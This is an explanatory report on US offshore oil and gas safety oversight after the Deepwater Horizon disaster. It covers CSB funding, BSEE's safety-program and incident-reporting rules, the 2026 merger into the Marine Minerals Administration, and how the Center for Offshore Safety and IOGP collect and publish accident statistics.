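A subpoena cannot produce a file that no longer exists. Halliburton's staff deleted the simulations in May and June 2010, months before the CSB issued any subpoenas. Investigators therefore need companies to preserve their records from the first day, with penalties heavier than $200,000 for a company of Halliburton's size.

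### The board's uncertain future

The CSB is still operating, but the White House's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 would close it by eliminating its funding, on the grounds that other agencies already do the same work. A House draft would have cut the board's funding from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. In May 2026, a chemical tank ruptured at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, and killed eleven workers. A House committee then approved $14 million for the board, as reported in KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026).

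After that vote, the full House, the Senate and the president still had to agree. In September President Trump signed a stopgap law that funds federal agencies until 11 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). The board is investigating the Longview accident, which could take up to two years, according to KLOG's *Nippon Dynawave Disaster Investigation Update*.

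If Congress closed the CSB, the law would still require the Department of the Interior or the Coast Guard to investigate a major offshore fire or spill and publish a report. But the CSB's Macondo investigation also examined whether federal regulation was adequate. To do the same, Interior would have to judge its own rules, and since July 2026 the bureau that enforces them has also leased the seabed to the companies it regulates.

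## What must operators report to the regulator, and what can the public see?

Federal rules require every operator on the Outer Continental Shelf to send the offshore regulator some information without being asked, whereas the Chemical Safety Board had to go to court for Transocean's documents. Operators must report accidents immediately or within 15 days, depending on the type. They must also file injury figures every year and an audit of their safety program every three years. They don't have to submit most of the program itself, and the public sees mainly industry totals and investigation reports on some accidents.

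The regulations still call the regulator BSEE, although it has been part of the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) since July 2026.

### Safety programs

Before Macondo, the American Petroleum Institute had a voluntary guide to managing offshore safety, Recommended Practice 75. In October 2010 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement (BOEMRE), which briefly replaced MMS, made the guide compulsory through *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). According to *Historical Information*, an archived page from the regulator's website, the rule treated the guide as a complete Safety and Environmental Management System (SEMS). BSEE announced that operators had until 15 November 2011 to put a SEMS in place.

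The SEMS rules cover how a company runs its operations, while other regulations cover the engineering of a well. Each operator writes its own program and must show it to BSEE on request, but does not need advance approval. The current rules, published as *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, list 17 elements, including written operating procedures, training, equipment maintenance, emergency plans and incident investigation.

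Some of these elements deal with problems that arose at Macondo. Under "management of change", an operator must review changes to equipment, materials, procedures or personnel before making them, and record the technical reason and the effect on safety. Such a review might have made BP write down why it was leaving out 15 centralizers and tell the people affected. The operator must also analyze the hazards of each facility, taking earlier incidents into account. Before a particular job, the supervisor on site goes through the steps and dangers with the crew, and everyone signs the result.

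BSEE revised the rules in April 2013. Its *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet* describes the main changes as more training, more authority for people in the field, and independent audits. Anyone on a facility, including a contractor's employee, may now stop work that poses an imminent danger, and the SEMS program must protect them from reprisals. The operator must identify one person with "ultimate work authority", who has the final say and decides when stopped work can resume. If a rig is working alongside a platform, that person's authority covers both.

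This at least settles who is in charge, which matters when two companies each expect the other to understand a pressure test. But people use their authority to stop work only if they see a danger, and the men on the Deepwater Horizon had persuaded themselves that the well was safe. The National Academies also found that the third edition of Recommended Practice 75, which the rules relied on, did not cover how to manage barriers that depend on human action, such as the negative pressure test.

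The National Commission had recommended the "safety case" model used around the North Sea, in which an operator has to persuade the regulator that it has the major risks of an installation under control. The Interior Department chose SEMS instead, although the National Academies noted that the department already reviewed plans for deepwater projects in much the same way, with good results. Extending that approach would require BSEE to hire many more technical experts and carry out inspections lasting several days, when most took a day or less.

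### Audits and corrective action plans

An outside firm must audit each program within two years of its start and every three years after that. The operator sends BSEE the audit plan at least 30 days ahead, and BSEE can change the list of facilities the auditors will visit. The audit team's leader must have no affiliation with the operator, but the other members can be the operator's employees, so the team as a whole may not be independent. The audit firm needs accreditation from a body that BSEE has approved. The rules draw on auditing standards from the Center for Offshore Safety, but operators do not have to join the center.

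Within 60 days after the audit ends, the operator must send BSEE the findings and a corrective action plan that names who will fix each deficiency. BSEE can object to the plan, check the repairs and order another audit at the operator's expense. It can also fine the operator or start proceedings to disqualify it from operating on the OCS.

The National Academies found that corrective action plans do not have to address the root cause of a deficiency. An operator whose crews are using outdated procedures could hand out new copies without asking why nobody had replaced the old ones. BSEE has acknowledged that it may need a new rule to correct this. BSEE's reports on the audits showed large differences in companies' commitment to SEMS, even though they all had to meet the same requirements.

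### What leaves the company

| Information | What the regulator gets | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analyses, procedures, records of changes | Copies on request | No routine publication |
| The operator's own incident investigations | Copies on request | No routine publication |
| Audit findings and corrective action plans | Every three years, within 60 days of the audit | General findings |
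| Incident reports | Immediately or within 15 days | Counts, and investigation reports on some incidents |
| Annual injury figures and hours worked | By 31 March | Industry totals |

Operators must also report failures of certain safety equipment, most of which go through SafeOCS.

The rules on internal investigations come closest to what the industry needed before Macondo. An operator must investigate any incident that had serious consequences, or that facility management or BSEE decides could have had them, so near misses count if someone recognizes them. The operator must then send the conclusions to similar facilities and appropriate staff, but only "within their organization." This rule doesn't require it to tell other companies. BSEE can ask to see an investigation, but it must first know about the incident.

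### Why the rules do not bind contractors

The SEMS rules address the companies they regulate as "you". The definition quoted by Louisiana Law Blog covers leaseholders, owners of operating rights, designated operators and their agents, and companies with a federal right to lay pipelines or use the seabed. All of them either hold permission from the government or act for someone who does. A drilling or cementing contractor has only its contract with the operator. Contractors also have little reason to fear being disqualified as operators, because they are not operators.

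BSEE regulates contractors indirectly by making operators responsible for them. An operator must review a contractor's safety record before hiring it, and the two must agree in writing on safety policies before work begins. The operator must check that the contractor's workers know their jobs, warn them of known hazards and evaluate their performance periodically. Caterers and cleaners are exempt. BSEE can judge an operator's program by how its contractors perform.

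These contractors accounted for 84% of the hours worked on the OCS in 2025 (58.4 million of 69.5 million), according to BSEE. In drilling and related well work, their share was 93%.

Holding one company responsible has some merit, since much of what went wrong at Macondo involved gaps between companies' responsibilities. But the National Academies concluded that the arrangement violates good practice, because whoever creates a risk should be responsible for managing it. North Sea regulators can require contractors to have effective safety management systems of their own. In US waters, a rig owner might see the same problem under three different operators and not have to report it to BSEE. Each operator would report only what happened on its own lease. Incident reports do name any contractor involved, so BSEE could identify the pattern if the events were serious enough to report.

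A contractor's employee can also report an unsafe condition directly to BSEE. Anyone may do so, anonymously if they prefer, without knowing whether the condition breaks a rule. Operators must post reporting instructions where workers will see them.

### Reporting an accident

The incident reporting rules are older than SEMS. The Minerals Management Service's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2006) revised them four years before Macondo, and their main categories have changed little since. The current text in the eCFR sets two deadlines.

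An operator must contact BSEE's district manager immediately about:

- any death, or an injury that requires evacuation;
- any loss of well control, fire or explosion;
- a significant release of hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas;
- structural damage that stops work, or a collision that does more than $25,000 of damage;
- any incident involving a crane or other lifting, or damage that disables safety equipment.

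Operators must call BSEE about certain incidents immediately after helping the injured and stabilizing the situation. For some of these incidents, BSEE accepts an electronic report within six hours instead of a call. Operators must also submit a written report within 15 days of the incident.

For other incidents, operators file only the written report. These incidents are injuries that keep someone from normal duties the next day, gas releases that cause a shutdown, occasions when workers have to gather for evacuation, and other damage above $25,000. The report identifies the operator, any contractor, the lease and the facility. It describes what happened and any corrective action, and estimates the cost of the damage.

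Almost everything on these lists has already caused harm or interrupted work. BSEE's *Incident and Spill Reports* (2019), the regulator's guidance to operators, counts a few near misses, such as a ship coming so close to a platform that the crew gathers for evacuation. But it excludes a kick that the crew controls with the blowout preventer, except in the Arctic. The operator records such a kick as one of many entries in its regular report on the well's activity. The kick that the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to notice in March 2010 would probably not require an incident report today.

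### An injury and a gas leak

Suppose a crane on a production platform lowers a pipe onto a contract worker's hand, and a helicopter takes him ashore for stitches. The operator must notify the district manager as soon as the crew has looked after him, then submit a written report on what he was doing, how long he will be off work and what the operator has changed. In the public table, BSEE's *Offshore Incident Statistics*, the accident counts once under "Injuries" and once under "Lifting", because the same event can fall into several categories. The table lists 192 injuries and 401 lifting incidents for 2025.

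The worker also appears in the operator's annual figures, as a contractor injured in production who could not do his normal job the next day. If he had needed only a butterfly bandage, he would not have appeared in either set of injury figures, because BSEE counts bandages as first aid and stitches as medical treatment. The operator would still have had to report the crane incident.

If gas leaks from a compressor and a detector shuts the machine down, the operator must send a written report within 15 days. The leak counts toward the year's gas releases, which totaled 121 in 2025. If workers had to gather for evacuation, the leak also counts in that category. If a technician stops the leak without shutting anything down and nobody has to gather, the operator normally doesn't have to report it.

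The public table does not show how large a leak was or how close the gas came to igniting, and the annual form has no line for gas releases. Injuries therefore appear in both sets of public figures, but gas leaks appear only in the table, even when they could have destroyed the platform.

The counts also depend on definitions. BSEE's 2019 guidance clarified that soot, charring or melting is enough for an incident to count as a reportable fire, even if nobody saw a flame. BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Performance Trends for Industry Benchmarking* (2025) acknowledges that this probably contributed to a rise in reported fires. Of the 160 fires that operators reported in 2024, 64% had no visible flame and 2% were in the most serious class.

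### Hours worked and the annual form

BSEE also needs to know how much work companies did, since injuries can fall simply because fewer people are working. It gets this from the *Performance Measures Data* form (BSEE-0131), which operators must file by 31 March for the previous calendar year. Filing was voluntary before the 2010 figures. For 2024, 52 companies filed, accounting for 99.3% of production.

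The form separates company employees from contractors, and production from drilling and construction. For each group and quarter, the operator enters the hours worked and the number of injuries and illnesses that needed more than first aid. It counts those that kept the person from normal work, called DART cases (days away, restricted or transferred), separately from the rest. The operator also reports the number and total volume of oil spills smaller than one barrel.

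Because people live where they work, BSEE (2022) instructs operators to leave out sleep and time off when counting the hours, and to include the working hours of pilots and boat crews. If several operators share a helicopter, they divide its crew's hours among them.

To get the injury rate, BSEE adds the two classes together, divides by hours worked and multiplies by 200,000, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. For 2025 there were 75 DART cases and 87 others:

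(75 + 87) ÷ 69,455,133 × 200,000 ≈ 0.47

That is about one case a year for every 200 full-time workers. BSEE also calculates losses of well control per million hours of drilling work. It measures fires against the number of platforms and active rigs, since equipment can catch fire even when nobody is working on it.

The injury counts are less reliable than the formula suggests. Before 2018, the form did not make clear whether its "recordable" line included DART cases, and operators read it differently, so some injuries may be counted twice in the older totals. Some operators also included COVID-19 illnesses from 2020 to 2022. BSEE (2025) attributed 104 DART cases among company employees in 2022 to COVID but counted only 100 DART cases in that group in total. The MMA has since said it cannot verify the COVID figures.

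The incident table and the annual form do not agree either. The table has 192 injuries for 2025 and the form has 162, even though the form also covers illnesses. Operators submit the data for the two at different times.

### What the public sees

Besides the incident table, BSEE publishes yearly spreadsheets, online databases, and reports on accidents it has investigated. District staff investigate many of these accidents, and BSEE can appoint a panel for the more serious ones. A panel can issue subpoenas and take testimony, and only its members and their experts may question witnesses. Under the regulations, a panel has no opposing parties and exists to find the cause and publish it, so in principle it resembles the Chemical Safety Board more than a court. Unlike the board, BSEE can also punish the companies it investigates.

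BSEE also issues safety alerts, short notices that describe an accident or hazard and recommend precautions. An alert or a panel report is far more useful than the table to someone on another rig, because it explains how an accident happened. But BSEE can write one only about events it knows about.

Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former official in the federal offshore program, has criticized the tables as late and incomplete. BSEE did not add the 2022 figures until about March 2024, a delay of 14 months, with no quarterly updates in between. The blogger recalled a manager who would not have tolerated a 14-day delay in quarterly statistics. BSEE has been quicker with data from the annual form, publishing the 2024 figures in September 2025, a little over five months after the filing deadline.

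The blog also objected to how BSEE counts deaths. On 29 December 2022, a helicopter crashed on the helideck of a Gulf platform and killed four workers. BSEE's incident table shows one death for 2022, although five people died. BSEE says that other agencies investigate helicopter, diving and lifeboat accidents. The blogger replied that an agreement with the Coast Guard makes BSEE responsible for helidecks, and that safety figures should not depend on jurisdiction anyway.

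BSEE's own table supports the complaint, because the bureau has not treated these deaths consistently, even though deaths should be the easiest of these events to count. The 2019 total of six deaths includes two from a helicopter crash and two from an accident with a lifeboat capsule. For 2024, one BSEE document from September 2025 lists three deaths under the bureau's jurisdiction, while its benchmarking slides from the same month list one under its jurisdiction and two outside it.

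The public also cannot easily compare operators. BSEE compiles safety profiles of companies and facilities, which it uses to choose inspections and to review each operator's performance every year. The National Academies found that BSEE does not publish these profiles, and thought wider access would help people understand how the industry was doing. The company figures from form BSEE-0131 are also private, and are labeled "intended for government use only" on the 2015 version of the form. This is odd, because the regulations make everything on BSEE's forms public apart from listed exceptions, and BSEE-0131 is not listed.

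Publishing the profiles would let workers, insurers and contractors see which operators had poor records. It might also encourage operators to report less, particularly where they have to judge for themselves whether an incident must be reported. That risk is smaller for deaths and evacuations, which are hard to hide, than for a brief gas leak that only the crew saw.

### The 2026 merger

The Trump administration announced in April 2026 that it would combine BSEE with the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handles leasing. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says that the two bureaus had duplicate leadership, computer systems and support staff, and that a single bureau could use its experts more effectively. Existing regulations all remain in force, so operators must still file the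 same reports.

The order also argues that the Deepwater Horizon disaster was mainly the fault of companies, not of how the government had organized MMS. The official investigations support the claim that companies were mainly at fault, but they also found that MMS staff were poorly trained, a problem that reorganizing the bureaus would not necessarily have fixed.

Stevenson (2026) reported in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that Democrats and environmental groups objected to the merger as a reversal of a central reform made after the disaster, and that former investigators warned it could weaken oversight. The reputation of the old agency, MMS, helped the critics' case. In 2008 the department's inspector general found that MMS employees had accepted gifts from the companies they regulated and used drugs with those companies' staff, according to Newsday. The offshore industry's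 trade group welcomed the merger, saying two agencies with overlapping duties could cause delays and inconsistent decisions.

A separate office still collects the royalties, so the merger does not fully restore MMS, and the most obvious conflict of interest is gone. But one director now oversees both leasing and safety, and will have to choose between them when a safety concern holds up a project. The order that gives the director both roles cites the administration's "energy dominance" priorities. The director has nine months to settle who has authority over safety enforcement, and must report to the secretary within a year on improvements to inspections. The order does not require anyone to publish that report.

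The regulator has already changed how it presents its figures. Its earlier annual tables went back to 2010 and listed the hours and injuries from form BSEE-0131 alongside deaths, fires, losses of well control, larger spills, inspections and violations. The BSEE table for 2025, published after the merger, starts in 2020 and contains only what operators enter on the form. The MMA explained that readers had been unsure which figures came from the form and which from other records, and said the omitted figures remained available elsewhere on its website. It also corrected errors from its reporting system in the figures for 2020 to 2024, although no year's total hours changed by as much as 1%.

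A note beside each row would have cleared up the confusion. The only figures related to process safety left in the annual table are for oil spills smaller than a barrel. To calculate how often crews lost control of a well per million hours of drilling, readers now have to find the losses in one table and the hours in another.

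## What does the Center for Offshore Safety measure and share?

The Center for Offshore Safety (COS) collects accident and maintenance figures from oil companies and their contractors, publishes totals each year, and circulates one-page accounts of incidents with the companies' names removed. It also accredits the firms that audit offshore safety programs. Membership is voluntary. Members worked 78% of the hours on the Outer Continental Shelf in 2024, but the center's reports for 2020 to 2024 include only three of the twelve occupational deaths there, according to Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog by a former federal offshore official. The center is part of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying group, although the National Commission had advised against that.

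### The nuclear industry's model

In January 2011 the National Commission recommended that offshore companies set up and pay for their own safety institute to work alongside the regulator. The commission's model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO.

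INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant roughly every two years to watch the staff at work, and then grades the plant. Some team members do the same jobs at other companies' plants, so they know where crews are tempted to take shortcuts. The grade is not public, but the company's chief executive sees it, and chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. The utilities' mutual insurer also considers the grade when setting premiums, so an executive who ignores a bad review faces a higher insurance bill as well as embarrassment.

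Nuclear companies care about one another's grades because a single bad accident could turn the public and the government against all of them. Offshore companies had just experienced something similar when the government suspended deepwater drilling for months after Macondo, even for companies that had nothing to do with the well. But oil companies compete for leases and guard their technology, which gives them more reason than nuclear companies to keep quiet about a failure.

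### A center inside API

The commission said API should not run the new institute, because API lobbied for the industry and had a record of opposing stricter safety rules. The industry still placed the Center for Offshore Safety within API.

API already had much of what a new body needed. It had written Recommended Practice 75, the safety management guide that the government had just made compulsory, and COS still bases its work on it. According to *Safety first, safety always* (Winter, 2022), an article by an API communications manager, about 275 of API's standards deal with offshore work. An independent institute would have had to find its experts in largely the same companies and would probably have taken longer to start. API's large membership also gave COS an easy way to grow. In 2021, COS stopped charging API members separate dues and cut the price for everyone else to $5,000 a year.

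The objection is that a lobbying group has an interest in publishing good news. API announced the center's first annual report in an April 2015 press release, which Oil and Gas Online published as *Center For Offshore Safety Report Highlights Industry's Safety Performance* (2015). In the release, Charlie Williams, then the center's executive director, said that the industry was "even safer than before", but a single year of figures could not show that anything had improved. He also said that nobody had published a report of this kind before, and the center planned to use it as the baseline for later comparisons.

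In Winter's article seven years later, the center's director, Russell Holmes, said that offshore oil and gas work was the safest it had ever been. The year before, in 2021, crews had lost control of wells at almost twice the rate of 2013, the previous peak, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). That rate is some evidence against Holmes's claim, but it covers the whole OCS and is based on only four events, so it doesn't prove that the work had become more dangerous.

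None of this means that API has tampered with the data. The center's reports have included unwelcome results, such as a sharp rise in serious incidents in 2020. API's lobbying role is more visible in how it describes the results than in the results. Still, members report their own figures, and readers have to trust that they are complete. Slides from the Center for Offshore Safety's *Continual Improvement of SEMS Auditing* webinar list a working group that reviews the data, under a committee that also produces the annual report. This review provides some check on the data, but a weaker one than an outside audit would.

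### Auditors and certificates

COS accredits the private firms that operators hire for federally required audits of their safety programs. In 2022 it was the only organization with federal recognition to do this, and it had accredited five firms, Winter reported. This gives the center some influence over operators that have never joined, because they need an accredited auditor too. Unlike INPO, which sends its own teams to inspect nuclear plants, COS does not inspect platforms itself.

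Companies can also earn a certificate for their safety management systems. Dozens of Center for Offshore Safety (COS) members have done so, including drilling contractors and service companies, which the federal SEMS rules do not bind directly. An operator choosing between two rig owners can at least ask whether each has a certificate. COS now offers certificates to offshore wind companies and to oil companies working outside US waters.

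The center's certificates and audits put less pressure on companies than INPO's reviews do. The center does not give companies grades for their chief executives to compare, and it has no equivalent of the nuclear insurer's premiums, which reflect INPO's reviews. A company can also leave the center, or never join, and continue to drill.

### Safety Shares and Learning from Incidents

API's *Key Improvements to Offshore Safety* lists the principles that COS members accept. One commits industry leaders to sharing data "to demonstrate a visible commitment to safety", which makes the sharing sound like publicity. But crews can use the center's most practical product.

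Since 2013 members have sent the center short accounts of incidents and near misses, which it publishes as Safety Shares. Each usually fills one page and covers what happened, what went wrong and what the company did about it, leaving out the company's name and other identifying details. The incidents can come from anywhere in the world, and anyone can download the Safety Shares for free. Recent ones describe a piece of corroded pipe that fell while a crew was dismantling a structure, a line from a service vessel that touched a mooring line, and a pulley assembly that failed during a heavy lift. Holmes, a retired Coast Guard captain, suggests that supervisors pick one that matches the day's task and discuss it with the crew before work starts.

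A Safety Share would have been a good way to share the lesson of the Sedco 711, a Transocean rig whose North Sea well flowed after a reassuring pressure test. But someone would still have had to choose to submit it, and Transocean is not a current member of the center, according to Bud's Offshore Energy.

The center's Learning from Incidents program looks for patterns across many events. It takes the more serious incidents that members report, adds "high value learning events" (less serious incidents and near misses that taught a company something useful), and sorts what went wrong into "areas for improvement". For 2021, the National Academies reported, the most common areas were these:

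- operating procedures or safe work practices (37%);
- the design or layout of a process or equipment (30%);
- the quality of task planning and preparation (26%).

Procedures have been the most frequent problem in members' data since 2014, according to API, and the center responded with a guide to writing and managing them. Pooling data is useful here because one company might see too few incidents to notice the pattern. But a heading like "operating procedures" is so broad that a manager may know to review the company's procedures without knowing which one is likely to lead to a death.

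### What the indicators count

COS sorts its figures into ten classes of Safety Performance Indicator (SPI). The numbers are labels and do not form a scale of severity. The National Academies set out the first four as the center's report on 2021 defined them:

| Indicator | What it counts |
|---|---|
| SPI 1 | Incidents with at least one of these results: a death; five or more injuries; a Tier 1 release; a loss of well control; damage of $1 million or more; an oil spill of at least 10,000 gallons into water |
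| SPI 2 | Less severe incidents with at least one of these: a Tier 2 release; a recordable injury; a collision that does more than $25,000 of damage; a mechanical lifting incident; a vessel or rig that drifts or drives off its position; an event involving a lifeboat, life raft or rescue boat; a loss of well control involving several barrier failures |
| SPI 3 | SPI 1 and SPI 2 incidents that involved an equipment failure |
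| SPI 4 | Incidents involving cranes or the handling of people or materials |

The tiers come from an API standard that ranks escapes of hazardous material, with the worst in Tier 1.

One incident can count in several classes, so adding the classes together would overstate the number of incidents. For example, if a worn part fails on a crane and the load drops, the incident may belong in SPI 2, SPI 3 and SPI 4.

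The National Academies' main criticism was that SPI 1 and SPI 2 combine injuries with process safety events, which makes them poor indicators of how likely a disaster is. A fatal fall adds one to SPI 1, and so does a blowout. The center publishes a count for each type of event within these two classes but does not calculate the rates. Readers would have to calculate them to find out whether members were getting better at controlling wells.

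COS calculates the overall rates in the same way as the regulator's injury rate, per 200,000 hours of work. For 2021 members reported 10 SPI 1 incidents in a little over 45 million hours:

10 ÷ 45,000,000 × 200,000 ≈ 0.044

That is roughly one serious incident a year for every 2,250 full-time workers. The rate fell by almost half from 2020, when it was 0.081, with 14 incidents in about 34 million hours.

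The fall in the incident rate from 2020 to 2021 is based on few incidents, 14 in 2020 and 10 in 2021. Members worked more hours in 2021, so if the risk per hour had been the same in both years, the 24 incidents would on average have split into about 10 in 2020 and 14 in 2021. Chance alone would produce a fall at least as large as the actual one about one time in ten. The earlier rise, from 4 incidents in 2019 to 14 in 2020, is much harder to attribute to chance, since members worked fewer hours in 2020.

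SPI 3 also varies widely. Equipment failures contributed to almost 60% of SPI 1 and SPI 2 incidents in 2017, 16% in 2020 and 35% in 2021. A single year's figure is therefore weak evidence of whether equipment is becoming more reliable.

### Results since 2013

The center's first report covered 2013. *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer*, an API blog post (Green, 2015), highlighted that the report recorded no deaths, no losses of well control and no oil spills of 10,000 gallons or more.

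| Year | Members' hours | Some reported results |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | More than 42 million, in the deepwater Gulf | No deaths or losses of well control |
| 2019 | 44 million, about 60% of all OCS hours | 4 SPI 1 incidents |
| 2020 | 34 million, about 67% | 14 SPI 1 incidents; 2 deaths |
| 2021 | More than 45 million | 10 SPI 1 incidents; 1 death |
| 2022 | About 75% of hours, by API's estimate that August | No deaths |
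| 2023 | 55.5 million | No deaths or Level 1 or 2 well control incidents |
| 2024 | 78% of OCS activity | No deaths |

Changes in membership make trends harder to interpret. Members' share of the hours rose from about 60% in 2019 to 78% in 2024, so the later figures cover a larger group of companies. The average could rise or fall because of who joined, even if no company became safer or more dangerous.

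COS members reported no losses of well control in 2013 or 2023, while BSEE (2024) counted seven and five across the whole OCS in those years. The center's figures leave out events that BSEE's table includes, because the 2013 figure covered only the deepwater Gulf and the 2023 figure covered only incidents that the center classed as Level 1 or 2. Members may also have been better than other operators at controlling their wells.

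Holmes reported no deaths in 2023 and wrote that serious incidents had fallen for a fourth consecutive year, which would mean they fell in 2020. But in the National Academies' figures, SPI 1 incidents more than tripled in 2020. He may have meant a different measure of "serious", but he did not define one.

He also reported that SPI 4 lifting incidents were down 51% from 2020. Starting from 2020 makes the improvement look larger, because the SPI 4 rate peaked that year at 0.945. It fell to 0.623 in 2021, so a good part of the improvement came in the first year. The first report had identified lifting as one of three areas needing more work, along with process safety and the use of proper procedures, and members do seem to have made progress on it. Holmes credited Safety Shares with measurable reductions in incidents, but these figures cannot separate the effect of the one-page bulletins from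 the effects of new equipment, better training or a change in the membership. Comparing crews that used the bulletins with crews that did not would be more convincing.

The most useful figure for process safety may be the share of planned critical maintenance, inspection and testing that members report to COS as completed on schedule. It can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt, whereas most of the SPIs count events that have already happened. The average was 96% in the first report. In 2021 contractors averaged 98.4%, but operators averaged only 89.2%, lower than in the preceding few years.

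The averages hide some poor results. In 2021, the worst operator completed on time only 72.4% of the maintenance it considered critical, and in 2018 one contractor completed only 60.3%. The report gives only the range of results, without the names that a company would want before hiring that contractor or working on that operator's platform.

### Who is missing?

Bud's Offshore Energy credits COS with strengthening companies' safety programs and spreading good practice, and it describes the center's indicators as accepted and their classification as logical. Its complaint is about missing data. The blog confirmed the 78% figure for 2024 using BSEE's data on hours worked, but pointed out that a share of hours does not show what share of incidents members reported.

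The difference could be large. If companies outside the center had incidents at three times the members' rate, members would account for 78% of the hours but only 54% of the incidents. Nobody knows the real ratio between the two rates, but the blog's list of nonmembers suggests that the two groups differ. It includes Cox, which had by far the most violations in 2024, and the troubled operator Fieldwood. But it also includes important operators such as LLOG, so not being a member is not in itself a sign of a bad safety record.

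Many of the operators that don't belong to the center work in shallower water on the continental shelf. BSEE's first three rounds of safety program audits found an average of 11 deficiencies per operator there, compared with 5 in deep water, according to the National Academies. Shelf wells tend to have lower pressure and would do less damage in a blowout, but the platforms are older and their owners often have less money. The companies that run shelf platforms under contract don't belong to the center either, and operators in the Pacific and Alaska regions don't take part.

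More surprisingly, only two drilling contractors, Helmerich & Payne and Valaris, are members. Transocean, Noble and Seadrill are not, so the center hears about an accident on one of their rigs only if the rig is working for a member. This is a serious gap, since an accident on a Transocean rig led the industry to set up the center.

The blog tested the center's coverage with deaths, because they are the easiest incidents to verify. COS reported three for 2020 to 2024, a quarter of the twelve occupational deaths in BSEE's data. (At least eight more people died offshore in those years of what BSEE classified as non-occupational causes. The blog thinks the industry should take an interest in those too.)

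That comparison fairly shows what the reports leave out, but it is less fair as a judgment of members' honesty. Six of the nine missing deaths happened at non-members' facilities, which a report on members' performance would naturally exclude. Four of those six deaths came from the helicopter crash of December 2022, so the figure of a quarter depends heavily on one accident. Such a report is misleading, though, when API or the center uses it to describe the safety of the whole industry. A reader who saw "no deaths" for 2022 would not guess that five people died on the OCS that year.

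The death in 2024 is more damaging. According to the blog Bud's Offshore Energy, it happened during an operation for a COS member, yet the center reported no deaths. Another post on the blog places the accident during decommissioning, which the center's own Safety Shares cover. If a death can be left out of the count, less visible incidents probably can be too.

### Names and compulsory reporting

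Under the blog's proposal, all operators would take part and report everything, and the regulator would require this if necessary, perhaps through the SEMS rules. An independent body with no ties to a lobbying group would collect and audit the reports and publish the names of the companies responsible for SPI 1 and SPI 2 incidents.

Holmes has argued that anonymity encourages companies to share voluntarily and to reflect openly on their mistakes, though he was writing about Safety Shares and not answering the blog. The center has also tried to widen its coverage by cutting its dues. Lower dues may attract a small operator for whom the cost mattered, but they are unlikely to persuade Transocean or Seadrill, which could easily afford to join.

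Anonymity makes more sense for near misses, which a company can keep to itself, than for serious accidents, which operators must already report to BSEE. Anyone can download BSEE's incident spreadsheets, which name the operator and the facility. The center could therefore name the companies involved in most SPI 1 incidents and reveal little that a determined reader couldn't already find. It could continue to publish its Safety Shares without names.

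## What has the industry shared worldwide through IOGP?

The International Association of Oil and Gas Producers (IOGP), a trade body, has pooled its members' accident figures since 1985, about 25 years before the Center for Offshore Safety existed. It publishes rates of death and injury, counts of leaks, and short accounts of fatal accidents and near misses, without naming the companies they came from. Most of this is free to the public. Before Macondo, though, its main statistics counted people killed or hurt, so a well that flowed without injuring anyone would not have appeared in them.

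### Who submits, and what others can see

IOGP's operating members are oil companies from around the world. Each year they can submit safety figures for their own staff and contractors, covering work on land and at sea. IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026) describes the result as the largest safety database in the "upstream" industry, which finds and produces oil and gas but does not refine it. Members do not have to contribute. In 2020, 48 of the 58 operating members did, according to JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers. In 2023, 58 of 71 did, according to a draft of IOGP's annual safety report (IOGP, 2026), so the share that did not contribute was a little under a fifth in each year.

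IOGP lists the companies that contributed but replaces their names with codes in the results, so readers can't tell which rate belongs to which company. Its secretariat knows which company is which and contacts companies about figures that look wrong. The committees that help check the data see only the codes. Each company also answers a questionnaire about how well its figures match IOGP's definitions, and the secretariat can leave out a suspicious figure that the company can't confirm. These checks might catch a misplaced decimal point, but they would probably miss an injury that a company never entered.

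IOGP members see little that the public does not. Anyone can search the online database and read the reports. Members can also download, in editable form, the numbers behind the charts and the causes assigned to accidents.

### The fatal accident rate

The fatal accident rate is the number of employees and contractors killed per 100 million hours worked. It leaves out members of the public. JPT reported 32 deaths in 4,159 million hours for 2024:

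32 ÷ 4,159,000,000 × 100,000,000 ≈ 0.77

If a full-time employee works 2,000 hours a year, that is one death a year for every 65,000 workers. Five more people died than in 2023, but the rate fell by 6% because members reported 26% more hours, after a 28% rise the year before. Increases that large are probably due as much to changes in which companies submitted figures as to changes in how much work they did.

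The 2025 figures, published on 18 June 2026, were much worse. In *Monthly Reflections June 2026*, IOGP's safety director, Frost (2026), reported 52 deaths in 7% fewer hours worked. The fatality rate rose by 75%, which puts it at about 1.35, and was 62% above the average for the previous five years.

| Year | Deaths | Fatal accidents | Hours (millions) | Deaths per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
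| 2012 | 88 | 52 | about 3,700 | about 2.4 |
| 2020 | 14 | 12 | 2,544 | 0.55 |
| 2022 | 33 | 29 | about 2,570 | 1.28 |
| 2023 | 27 | 17 | 3,291 | 0.82 |
| 2024 | 32 | 21 | 4,159 | 0.77 |
| 2025 | 52 | 40 | about 3,870 | about 1.35 |

A single accident can distort this rate. ISHN's *Oil, gas industry fatalities down globally* (2013) reported that a pipeline explosion killed 31 people in 2012. Without that explosion, the rate would have fallen to about 1.5 in 2012 instead of rising 27% from 2011. The increase in 2025 is harder to attribute to one accident, because 35 of the 40 fatal accidents killed one person each. Fatal accidents per hour worked roughly doubled from 2024 but were still slightly less frequent than in 2022, so 2025 may have been a return to an earlier level after two unusually good years.

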